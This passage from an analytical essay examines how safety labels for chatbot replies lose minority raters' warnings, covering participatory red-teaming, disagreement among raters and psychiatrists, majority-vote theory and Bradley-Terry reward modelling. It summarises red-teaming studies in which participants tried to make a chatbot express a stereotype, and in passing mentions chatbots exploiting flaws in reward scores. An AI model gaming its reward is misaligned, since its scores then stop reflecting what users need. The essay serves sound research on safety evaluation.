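Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who face a stereotype that they are less able. The researchers chose participants for their experience of this stereotype, which applicants had to describe. The participants made 82 attempts to get a chatbot to express the stereotype, and they themselves judged 52 of the attempts successful and 16 unsuccessful.

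They called the other 14 attempts, one in six, ambiguous, an option the researchers had added to a four-point scale like STAR's. A forced choice would have hidden this uncertainty, which existed even among the people closest to the harm. The study does not show how many of the 52 successes an outside panel would have passed.

Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and they left believing that other people valued their group less, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The study had no control group, so some of the distress could have come from doing 45 minutes of demanding work. Even so, a project that depends on a few specialists for one kind of harm will keep exposing the same people to it.

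Small rater pools also cause a statistical problem. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several languages and cultures, assigns each reply to three bilingual raters with experience of the place concerned. For India, it had four raters each for Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. If two of the four raters for a language tend to miss the same kind of harm, both will be on half of the possible panels of three, where they can outvote the third rater.

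### What should a red-teaming record keep?

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that red teams often cannot correct measurement problems afterwards unless they logged their data in fine detail. For disagreement over harm, the details most easily lost are the attacker's own rating, the reason for it and the attacker's relevant background.

The attacker's rating needs its own field, because three reviewers would still outvote an attacker who joined the panel as a fourth voter. In a pilot evaluation that included red-teaming, the US standards agency NIST (2025) collected both expert raters' judgments and the testers' own perceptions, so the two can be compared. An "unsure" option is also worth including.

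A written reason lets another person check a rating. A reviewer can look up whether a decongestant interacts with an antidepressant, but can't check a 4 out of 4 given without a reason. The workers in the Anthropic study wrote down their plan before the attack, which explains what they wanted to achieve but not why they thought they had succeeded. Kim and colleagues had participants explain each rating and mark the passages they based it on.

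Raters often skip explanations when they are optional. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues studied the comments that raters left on the DIVE images. Raters commented on only 17 percent of the items they judged, and a third of the raters never commented. Yet the comments included concerns that the fixed categories did not cover, such as fright at red paint that looked like blood.

Information about an annotator's background is useful only if the record links it to their ratings. The Anthropic team surveyed its workers anonymously, so it could not study how their demographics related to their attacks. Four years later, *Pluralis v0.1* still gathered part of its demographic data through an anonymous survey after the work ended. Anonymity protects people who do unpleasant work, and a full profile could identify them. A coded identifier with a short description, such as "pharmacist"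 or "grew up speaking Tamil", would give a reviewer most of what they need with less risk of identifying the worker.

The majority label can then go in a separate column, because if it replaced the other entries, the pharmacist's discovery would look the same as a failed attack.

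## Are the raters who dissent right?

A lone flag can mean that the rater knows something the others don't, made a mistake, or has a different view of what counts as harm. There is evidence for all three.

### What specialists recognise

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared the labels of two Chicago community members with those of two social work students who had only studied the community. They labelled 1,851 tweets with images, marking each for aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets came from 173 users in the online network of a young woman who had belonged to a Chicago gang.

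A local violence-prevention organisation picked the community members for their knowledge of gangs and local slang. The researchers wanted to learn from them what aggression looked like, so they gave them no definition of it. The students had a briefing on local rivalries, spent a week reading users' profiles and practised on 100 tweets with feedback.

The table shows how closely the labels matched, as a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

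| Labels compared | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student and student | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Community expert and community expert | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Both students and both experts | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The community experts agreed with each other much more than the students did on aggression, the label closest to harm. The students agreed more on loss, so local knowledge did not make every label more consistent.

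Interviews about 60 of the tweets showed what the experts had noticed. One expert recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison and labelled the tweet as loss. Both knew that the faces in a drawing belonged to local rappers who had been killed. They also distinguished "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect.

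Other people can check most of these claims. A student who learned that the rappers were dead would presumably change the label. It is harder to say that the experts were right about aggression, since the researchers let them define it. The experts also admitted that they sometimes picked the wrong label by accident, so even a flag raised by only one specialist can be a mistake.

Knowledge can also lead raters to flag less. A rater who cannot tell the two hand signs apart might see a threat in both. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared crowdworkers' labels for nearly 7,000 tweets with those of feminist and anti-racist activists, whom the study treated as experts. The crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, though perhaps partly because those labels were easier to learn.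 In DICES, by contrast, the experts flagged far more than the crowd, so expertise can lead raters to flag either more or less.

### Working out a rater's rule

Asking raters why they flagged an item takes time, and people often give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions. Oesterling and colleagues instead tried to infer each rater's reasons from the labels, using a tool they call an Annotator Policy Model.

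The researchers begin with a list of concepts that might matter for safety, such as "ammunition" or "model: changing the subject". A language model marks which concepts appear in each conversation, without judging whether they are harmful. An algorithm then searches for rules that reproduce one rater's labels. Each rule is a combination of concepts, for example "a false claim, and the model changes the subject". A conversation counts as unsafe if any rule matches it, and safe otherwise. Finally, the researchers fit the same kind of model to the experts' gold labels and look for rules that appear only in the rater's model.

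In a test of the method, GPT-4o played two raters, one who considered weapons harmless and one who considered drugs harmless. The fitted models recovered this difference. Models were also fitted to the labels of five language models. On new examples from BeaverTails, the rules matched 71 to 83 percent of the labels, but for one of the five language models, they caught only 47 percent of the replies it had labeled unsafe.

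Results for human raters are probably less certain because each person in DICES labelled only 350 conversations. With so many concepts to combine, some rules will fit by chance.

The comparison with the DICES gold labels showed three patterns among the conversations that raters flagged and experts passed. In the first, raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said, even though the chatbot's reply was harmless. The instructions were to judge the reply, so this was a mistake.

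Wang and colleagues found the same habit in raters' comments on the DIVE images. Raters were supposed to put the image first, but many also judged the prompt behind it. One rater, who judged the two separately, wrote that an image was not harmful "but the prompt definitely is." Others may have let the prompt affect their rating of the image, which we could tell only from their comments. Finding the habit in a different task, by a different method, makes it more likely that the DICES rule describes something real.

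In the second pattern, raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more willing to accept it. In the third pattern, raters objected to follow-up questions that invited the user to keep talking about a harmful topic.

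Oesterling and colleagues reasonably attribute the last two patterns to an unclear policy. A friendly question about a conspiracy theory does not endorse it, but it could encourage the user to continue. The analysis does not count how often each pattern occurs, so it cannot show what share of the minority flags in DICES were mistakes.

A fitted rule also doesn't show whether the rater was right to follow it. One rule that distinguished college-educated raters applied to a conversation in which the chatbot seemed to give medical advice by recommending tea for a cough. These raters may have been better informed about medical risks, or just warier of anything that resembled medical advice. The method would probably miss the pharmacist from the earlier example, because one conversation about decongestants out of 350 is too little data to learn a rule from.

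### Raters who contradict themselves

Some flags may not reflect a settled judgment. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, and found 44 cases in which a person scored the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases do not show how common such inconsistency is.

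They had no exact repeats for harm, so they used three pairs of prompts from PluriHarms that made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points about 17 percent of the time. The figure was 5 percent for a pair about Goldman Sachs, 22 percent for one about finding software vulnerabilities and 24 percent for one about sabotaging a nuclear reactor. Lack of technical knowledge may explain part of the gap, and some raters may have seen a real difference between the wordings.

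Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. If so, random or careless judgments would often decide the vote. But "inconsistent" has an unusual meaning in this analysis. It does not refer to people who changed their answer to a repeated item. The measure compares how much a rater's scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across prompts in general:

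inconsistency = variance within the theme / expected variance for the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

A rater who scores every self-harm prompt around 90 looks consistent on this measure, while one who gives mild prompts a 20 and severe ones a 90 looks inconsistent, although the second rater may be paying closer attention. So removing "inconsistent" raters could remove some of the people who are best at telling degrees of harm apart.

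The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make the combined label more lenient. But some raters may regard whole topics as harmful, in which case they would give high scores that vary little within a theme.

The 18.6 percent figure probably combines two separate comparisons. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed label when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Together that is 28 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, almost exactly the published figure. If the figure does combine the two, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11 percent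 of the labels. Without a gold label, we can't tell whether those changes were improvements.

### When psychiatrists disagree with one another

If a minority of raters flagged something only because they knew more than the others or had made a mistake, specialists in the same field should mostly agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scoring guide and practising together, then scored eight qualities of each reply from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

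| Quality | ICC for a single rater |
|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 0.295 |

By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, where their scores differed from the panel's mean by 0.60 points on average. Suicidal thoughts (0.60) and self-harm (0.57) came next. They disagreed least on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, or ADHD (0.46). The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 points. These figures also combine all eight qualities, so the psychiatrists did not necessarily disagree more about danger.

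In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was lenient if it couldn't. Rater B worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat and not seek help. Rater C stressed that a reply that suits one culture may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot has no information about the user's circumstances.

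The raters disagreed most clearly about boundaries, meaning whether the reply made the chatbot's limits clear. Rater C gave 92 percent of replies a 2, and said in the interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A accepted replies that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Rater A scored 4. If a score of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, Rater C flagged nearly every reply and Rater A flagged almost none.

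Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that further training could not resolve. The scoring guide may also have contributed to the disagreement. It reserved a 4 for replies with a "clear role statement" that recommended professional care when needed, which favours Rater C. But it described a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that had no disclaimer, did not overstep and suggested seeing a doctor fitted neither description. A clearer guide could have brought the scores together without changing anyone's mind, but its author would have had to decide whether a disclaimer is necessary.

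The paper also seems to misread its own harm scale. It says that higher scores mean more harm, and concludes from Rater C's high averages (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood) that Rater C saw the most danger. In the scoring guide, however, a severity score of 5 means "no foreseeable harm" and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The other two psychiatrists also averaged about 4 or higher, so if high scores meant danger, all three would have considered most of the replies seriously harmful while also rating them as largely correct.

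Under the guide's definition, Rater C saw the least danger and Rater B the most. Rater C was therefore strict about professional conduct but not about harm, and if only one rater flagged a reply as harmful, it would more often have been Rater B. The definition also means that most replies were close to the safe end of the scale. ICC is low when items hardly differ, so the low values for harm may partly reflect a shortage of dangerous replies.

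Three psychiatrists are enough to show that experts disagree, but only one of them held each outlook, so we can't separate the effect of the outlook from that person's habits with a five-point scale. The psychiatrists also explained their outlooks after they had finished rating, so they may have been making sense of ratings they had already given.

Larger groups of clinicians disagree too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, outside experts reviewed over 1,800 replies. OpenAI reported that clinicians reached the same verdict, desirable or undesirable, 71 to 77 percent of the time.

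The 74 percent agreement sounds much better than the ICC values above, but it is not corrected for chance. Kappa would be 0.48 if clinicians called half of the replies undesirable, and only 0.19 if they called a fifth undesirable.

Psychiatrists agree on some questions. For *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), clinicians wrote questions about diagnosis, treatment and monitoring that had one correct answer, and settled conflicts by debate. They also wrote 57 questions about triage and record-keeping, such as whether to admit a patient against their will, that had several defensible answers. Eight clinicians rated those answers, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.8 across questions. The team had made these questions ambiguous on purpose, so the low values don't show how often clinicians disagree in practice.

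Psychiatrists can usually establish who is right when only one of them objects to a drug dose, but when only one would admit a patient, they may agree on all the facts and still weigh freedom and safety differently.

### How can a project tell which reading applies?

Four kinds of evidence help to separate the readings, though none is enough by itself. The table shows what to expect under each reading. It lists slips, such as clicking the wrong button, separately from misunderstandings of the task.

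| Evidence | Knowledge | Slip | Misunderstood task | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater flags the item again | Usually | Rarely | Usually | Usually |
| Other dissenters agree | If they have the same knowledge | Only by chance | If they made the same mistake | If they share the values |
| Others accept the stated reason | Usually, if they can check it | No | Not after rereading the instructions | Some do |
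| Later outcomes support the flag | Usually | Only by chance | Only by chance | Outcomes may not settle it |

Repeat ratings are good at catching slips. Suppose half of all lone flags are slips and half are settled judgments. If raters repeat 5 percent of their slips and 90 percent of their settled judgments, then about 95 percent of the repeated flags are settled judgments. Those judgments could still be wrong, since a rater who blames the chatbot for the user's words will probably do so again.

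Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5 to 8 percent of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. But a random sample of 5 percent would include only one in 20 lone flags. Checking particular flags would require repeating those items deliberately, mixed with others so that the rater doesn't notice. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so the study cannot show how stable their scores were.

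**Agreement among dissenters** is stronger evidence that they are right when the project chooses the group in advance. If two pharmacists each wrongly flag 5 percent of safe replies, independently, they will both flag the same safe reply only once in 400 on average. In a pool of 100 raters with the same error rate, an average of five people will wrongly flag any given safe reply, so finding a few who agree is no evidence of expertise. On a panel of three, a lone dissenter has nobody to agree with, and a project would need to bring in another person with the same background to see whether they agree.

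Others can check **a stated reason**, such as the pharmacist's claim that the two drugs interact. If a rater writes that the user's request was disgusting, a reviewer can see that the rater judged the wrong part of the conversation. But a rater who finds an image degrading may give a reason that everyone understands and only some accept.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this last case. They used GPT-4o to sort raters' comments by the moral concerns they expressed. Comments about protecting people from harm, or about purity (a concern linked to disgust), were associated with higher harm ratings and slightly less agreement about the image.

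People may not know their real reasons for a judgment, but this matters little when the judgment is a factual claim. If two drugs interact, a flag saying so is correct whatever prompted it. A bigger risk is that raters give in to a confident colleague. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions can produce conformity, so it is safer for each rater to read the dissenter's reason and record a new judgment alone.

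Later outcomes would be the best test of a prediction that a reply will hurt someone, but they are seldom available. The psychiatrists pointed out that a reassuring reply can feel supportive and still delay treatment for years, which nobody can see by reviewing a single reply. Agreement between experts doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

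Sometimes a project can ask the people concerned. In DIVE, Black raters reported the highest average harm to themselves of any ethnic group, at 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 4. Every group except White raters predicted more harm than that to other people, with averages from 1.12 to 1.24. The raters as a group seem to have overestimated how harmful others in the pool would find the images, unless they were thinking of people outside it, such as children.

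## When does majority vote discard a correct minority?

The usual argument for majority vote comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It covers choices between two answers, one of which is correct, so it applies to the pharmacist's claim about the decongestant but not to a disagreement about values. Condorcet assumed that votes are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. He also assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

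For an odd number n of raters who are each right with probability p:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. If each rater is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right 65 percent of the time, a vote of five 68 percent, and a vote of 101 about 98 percent. Larger groups do better because the share of raters who are right settles close to p, just as the share of heads in a long run of tosses settles close to a coin's bias. When p is below one half, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If each rater is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

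### Harms that most raters miss

Raters can be good at recognising safe replies and bad at recognising harmful ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* gives a version of the theorem that requires voters to be right more often than wrong in each possible state of the world. Jurors, for example, must beat a coin toss both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For safety labels, raters must recognise harmful replies more than half the time, however well they do on safe ones. This must hold for each kind of harm separately, because a pool that catches nearly every threat of violence may still miss most drug interactions.

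Majority vote doesn't require raters to be equally good. In a very large group, their average chance of being right only has to be above one half. For a rare harm, the relevant number is therefore the pool's average sensitivity to it.

Suppose 20 percent of the raters in a large pool are specialists who flag the harm 90 percent of the time, and the rest flag it 10 percent of the time. A randomly chosen rater flags it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The table shows what happens as panels drawn from this pool get larger.

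| Raters on the panel | At least one specialist present | Majority flags the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% |
| 3 | 49% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 11.4% |
| 11 | 91% | 4.1% |
| 21 | 99% | 0.9% |

Adding raters makes it more likely that somebody on the panel can recognise the harm, and less likely that the final label records it.

An objection from the philosopher David Estlund, which Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss, helps explain how sensitivity can fall so low. An answer that is much more specific than the alternative can seem unlikely even if it is true. For example, "this reply endangers people who take one older type of antidepressant" is very specific, and a rater with no reason to suspect it will probably choose "this reply is fine".

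Raters' sensitivity can fall further when harmful replies are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment on visual search. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Reading chatbot replies is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ. But raters who see hundreds of harmless replies in a row could well become worse at noticing the next harmful one.

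### How many specialists does a vote need?

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, adapt Condorcet's theorem to data in which some classes are rare. They divide the raters separately for each class, since someone can be reliable on common items and unreliable on rare ones. For a harmful class, let g be the share of specialists, whose sensitivity is more than 1/2 + δ. Let b be the share of raters whose sensitivity is one half or lower, and U the lowest sensitivity among them. As the number of raters grows, majority vote recovers the class if

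g(1 + 2δ) + 2bU > 1

Halving both sides gives g(1/2 + δ) + bU > 1/2. The left side is the pool's lowest possible average sensitivity under this description, so the condition again requires average sensitivity to exceed one half. The theorem requires this for every class and assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true class.

If the other raters almost never see the harm, U is close to zero and the condition simplifies to

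g > 1/(1 + 2δ)

Specialists with a sensitivity of 0.9 have a margin of δ = 0.4, so they must make up about 56 percent of the pool to win the vote. If they caught the harm only 60 percent of the time, they would need to be 83 percent of it. Even perfect specialists would need to be a majority of the pool, because nobody else would vote with them.

In the example pool, the other raters have a sensitivity of 0.1, which lowers the required share of specialists from 56 to 50 percent, but the actual share is only 20 percent. A developer could also meet the condition by keeping the same specialists and training the other raters until their sensitivity passes 0.4, which would bring average sensitivity above one half. Just above that level, most raters would still miss the harm more often than not, but a large panel would usually flag it.

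The theorem describes very large panels, so a small panel can meet its condition and still be unreliable. If average sensitivity is 0.55, a majority vote of three annotators catches only 57 percent of the harmful replies.

### Two ways to lose a correct flag

In the example pool, a panel of three has no specialist 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This is a sampling loss, because no way of counting the votes can supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. A non-specialist will still happen to flag the harm on about 27 percent of these panels, but a developer can't rely on that.

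An aggregation loss occurs when at least one rater flags the harm but the majority does not. A panel of three has exactly one specialist 38 percent of the time. That specialist flags the harm 90 percent of the time, but the majority flags it only 17 percent of the time, because the specialist's flag prevails only if at least one of the other two raters agrees. With two specialists, the majority flags the harm 83 percent of the time, but only about 10 percent of panels have two.

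Across all panels, 41 percent of the harmful replies get no flags, 43 percent get exactly one, and 17 percent get flags from a majority of raters. Majority vote discards the lone flags, 69 percent of which come from specialists and the rest from other raters who happened to notice the harm.

A developer can reduce aggregation loss by making better use of the votes, but reducing sampling loss requires different raters or larger panels. Larger panels help only if the developer also stops using majority vote, as the table of panel sizes shows.

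Singer and colleagues tested several ways of combining votes on existing datasets, and two of their results look like examples of these two losses. On bird images with 39 raters each, majority vote recovered only about 55 percent of the less common class. An older method that estimates each rater's pattern of errors recovered 85 percent from the same votes, so majority vote had discarded information that the votes contained. On HITSpam, with about 23 raters per item, majority vote recovered 10 percent of the less common class, and none of the other methods did better. Either the raters could not recognise those items, or the reference labels followed a standard that the raters did not share.

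The benchmark also has a small example of majority vote doing worse with more raters. Three of its most unbalanced datasets appear to be versions of the same collection, in which people judged sentiment about the weather and the rarest class has about nine items. Majority vote recovered a third of that class with about six raters per item, and a ninth with 20. The theorem predicts such a decline when most raters miss a class. But with nine items, the difference is only two labels, and different people may have rated the two versions.

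### Why overall accuracy hides the loss

Suppose that 2 percent of replies contain the harm from the earlier example, and that each rater wrongly flags 5 percent of safe replies.

| Labelling method | Overall accuracy | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 93.6% | 26% |
| Majority of three | 97.6% | 16.8% |
| Majority of 21 | 98.0% | 0.9% |
| Label everything safe | 98.0% | 0% |

As the panel grows, majority vote misses more harmful replies, but accuracy rises because the vote removes even more false alarms on the 98 percent of replies that are safe. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the larger panel was an improvement, even though the labels from 21 raters are hardly better than approving every reply.

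A single rater who is right 93.6 percent of the time seems to satisfy Condorcet's competence assumption easily, but the independence assumption fails. Raters tend to be right together on safe replies and wrong together on harmful ones, which is why Dietrich and Spiekermann consider the two states separately.

Some results that favour majority vote also depend on using accuracy as the measure. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) worked out when majority vote is the optimal way to combine binary labels, meaning that no other rule gets more labels right on average. If all raters make mistakes at the same rate ρ on both classes, and ρ is below one half, majority vote is optimal exactly when each class makes up more than ρ of the items.

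When harm is rarer than that, the most accurate rule flags even fewer replies than majority vote does. If three raters each make mistakes 10 percent of the time and 2 percent of replies are harmful, a reply that exactly two of them flag has only about a 16 percent chance of being harmful, because false alarms on the many safe replies outnumber true flags. The most accurate label is therefore "safe" unless all three raters flag the reply. Yet a developer might reasonably want someone to look at a reply with a 16 percent chance of causing serious harm.

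The loss can also make a harm look less common than it is. Singer and colleagues show that when their condition holds for every class, the share of items a large panel assigns to each class approaches the true share. The example pool fails the condition, and the labels from a panel of 21 would almost never record the harm. Anyone using those labels to decide which specialists to recruit would see little reason to recruit any.

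Raters' individual labels may already be skewed before any vote. Shi, Li and Huang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds with Sparse and Imbalanced Annotations*, examined 1,000 photographs of scenes such as coasts and streets, with about 2.5 labels each. They found that the eight classes were less balanced in the raters' labels than in the true labels. They attribute this to the small number of labels per image, though raters who favour common answers would produce the same pattern.

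### Shared blind spots

Raters can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes such as shared evidence, concepts and working conditions.

Average sensitivity can hide a kind of case that most raters get wrong. Suppose that raters catch 95 percent of crude insults against a group and 25 percent of coded ones, and that the two are equally common. Average sensitivity is 60 percent, which seems to meet Condorcet's condition. But a majority of three catches 57 percent of the insults, and a majority of 21 only about 50 percent, because it flags nearly all of the crude ones and almost none of the coded ones. Adding more raters would not help. *Odds Law* (2026) states that, in general, as a panel grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the share of situations in which the average voter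 is more likely wrong than right.

Dietrich (2008) argued that Condorcet's two assumptions, that raters err independently and that each is right more often than not, are not justified at the same time. Sorting replies into finer categories, such as crude and coded insults, makes independence plausible, because raters no longer share many hidden causes of error within a narrow category. But some narrow categories will consist of misleading cases, on which most people are wrong. Across a broad category, most raters may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated.

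Correlation also makes a panel less informative than its size suggests. *Odds Law* gives the effective number of independent voters as

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where γ is the correlation between votes. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand raters are worth about ten independent ones. This formula describes how much a panel's vote share varies by chance, and does not show whether the panel is right. The effect can be large when models do the rating: in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items.

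Majority vote also amplifies small biases that raters share. In the earlier paper *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) studied raters who all give a label more often to items about one group than to items about another. They conclude that in small crowds, majority vote acts as a "bias accumulator rather than a filter". For example, if each rater catches 60 percent of the abuse aimed at one group and 40 percent of the abuse aimed at another, a majority vote of five raters catches 68 and 32 percent, so the gap grows from 20 points to 37.

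Correlation can also help the minority. If the specialists in the example pool all sat on panels together, a fifth of panels would consist entirely of specialists and the rest would have none. A majority of three would then catch 22 percent of the harmful replies instead of 17 percent. The rate is lower when specialists are spread evenly through the pool because each one usually sits with two people who can't recognize the same harms.

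### Where majority vote works well

Many rating tasks come close enough to Condorcet's assumptions for majority vote to be useful. If three raters each wrongly flag 5 percent of safe replies, independently, their majority wrongly flags only 0.7 percent. Most lone flags on safe replies are then slips or misreadings, and majority vote correctly removes them. The method needs no gold labels and no record of which raters are good at which tasks.

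Purificato and colleagues describe a sentiment dataset with two almost equally common classes and 20 raters per item. Individual labels were right 64 percent of the time, while majority vote was right 94 percent of the time. Majority vote also chose the same label on every item as a method that was given an estimate of the raters' error rates.

A crowd can outperform an individual specialist. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, people labelled medical images through an app, and a simple vote was right 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.7 percent for a single dermatologist. These are overall accuracy figures, so they do not show whether the crowd or the dermatologist would catch more cases of a rare and dangerous condition.

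Majority vote can also work for a less common harm if most raters recognise it. In the benchmark by Singer and colleagues, the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments has about 20 raters per comment, and its larger class is roughly six times the size of the smaller. Majority vote recovered 92 percent of the smaller class. However, the reference labels may reflect the views of similar raters, which would make majority vote look better than it is at finding harms those raters tend to miss.

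## Does fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model lose a minority's warnings?

A developer can skip the majority vote and train a reward model on every rater's individual choice. A warning from a fifth of the raters then enters the training data, but it may still not change what the chatbot tells its users.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a score r and assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

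The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a large lead for A gives nearly 100 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer reply A, and the other 20 percent see a harm in it and prefer reply B. If d is the gap r_A − r_B, the average loss is

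L(d) = −0.8 ln σ(d) − 0.2 ln σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.8, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.8, which gives d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If every rater had preferred A, the slope would never reach zero, and the gap would keep growing until training ended or a penalty on large scores stopped it. The dissent therefore makes the gap smaller, but A still gets the higher score.

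A majority vote before the fit removes this trace. If the developer reduces all the votes to one label, the data contain only wins for A, as if nobody had objected. Small panels preserve some of the dissent because B occasionally wins, which holds the gap to 2.15 with panels of three. The gap grows to 6.9 with panels of 21. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that many prominent projects take the vote before the fit.

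The Bradley-Terry model also includes an assumption about why raters disagree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the model. Each reply has a single true value, each rater adds a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's two biases follows the same bell-shaped curve for every pair of replies. Under these assumptions, the 20 percent who saw a harm are people whose bias happened to outweigh A's advantage in true value.

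### Do real reward models keep the smaller gap?

The ln 4 result assumes many votes on the same two replies. Sun and colleagues point out that in practice a reply usually appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, and unless similar replies drew similar objections, it can't learn that a fifth of raters would object.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on two preference datasets with several raters per pair. They trained one version on the majority labels and another on every individual vote. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the reply it favoured, where 0.5 means no preference.

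| Dataset and training labels | Pairs on which raters agreed | Pairs on which raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.786 | 0.798 |
| MultiPref, all votes | 0.669 | 0.663 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.751 | 0.722 |
| HelpSteer2, all votes | 0.718 | 0.678 |

Training on all votes made the models less confident, as the 80/20 example predicts, but it lowered their confidence on agreed pairs almost as much as on disputed ones. On MultiPref the two kinds of pair were practically indistinguishable. On HelpSteer2 the gap was three or four percentage points smaller for disputed pairs. When Zhang and colleagues used the size of the gap to pick out disputed pairs, the results were slightly worse than guessing.

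One likely explanation is that the models could not predict from the text which pairs people would dispute, and so made less confident predictions on all of them. These were small models, and a larger one might do better. The test sets were also small, with 127 to 298 pairs in each cell of the comparison. Most of the disputes also had little to do with harm. In the samples the researchers sorted by cause, refusals on safety grounds were a factor in 16 percent of the MultiPref disputes and none of the HelpSteer2 ones. Objections to a bomb recipe might be easier for a reward model to predict than objections to bullet points. Objections over a drug interaction would probably be harder to predict, since the reply reads like any other reassuring advice.

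### How does later training magnify the gap?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the developer next trains the chatbot to raise its scores, with a penalty that holds it near its starting behaviour so that it doesn't exploit flaws in them. The training goal is

maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained chatbot, starting chatbot)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for different replies have moved from where they began. A small β allows a lot of movement. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the exact solution, in which the probability of each reply is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). For two replies this means

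new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

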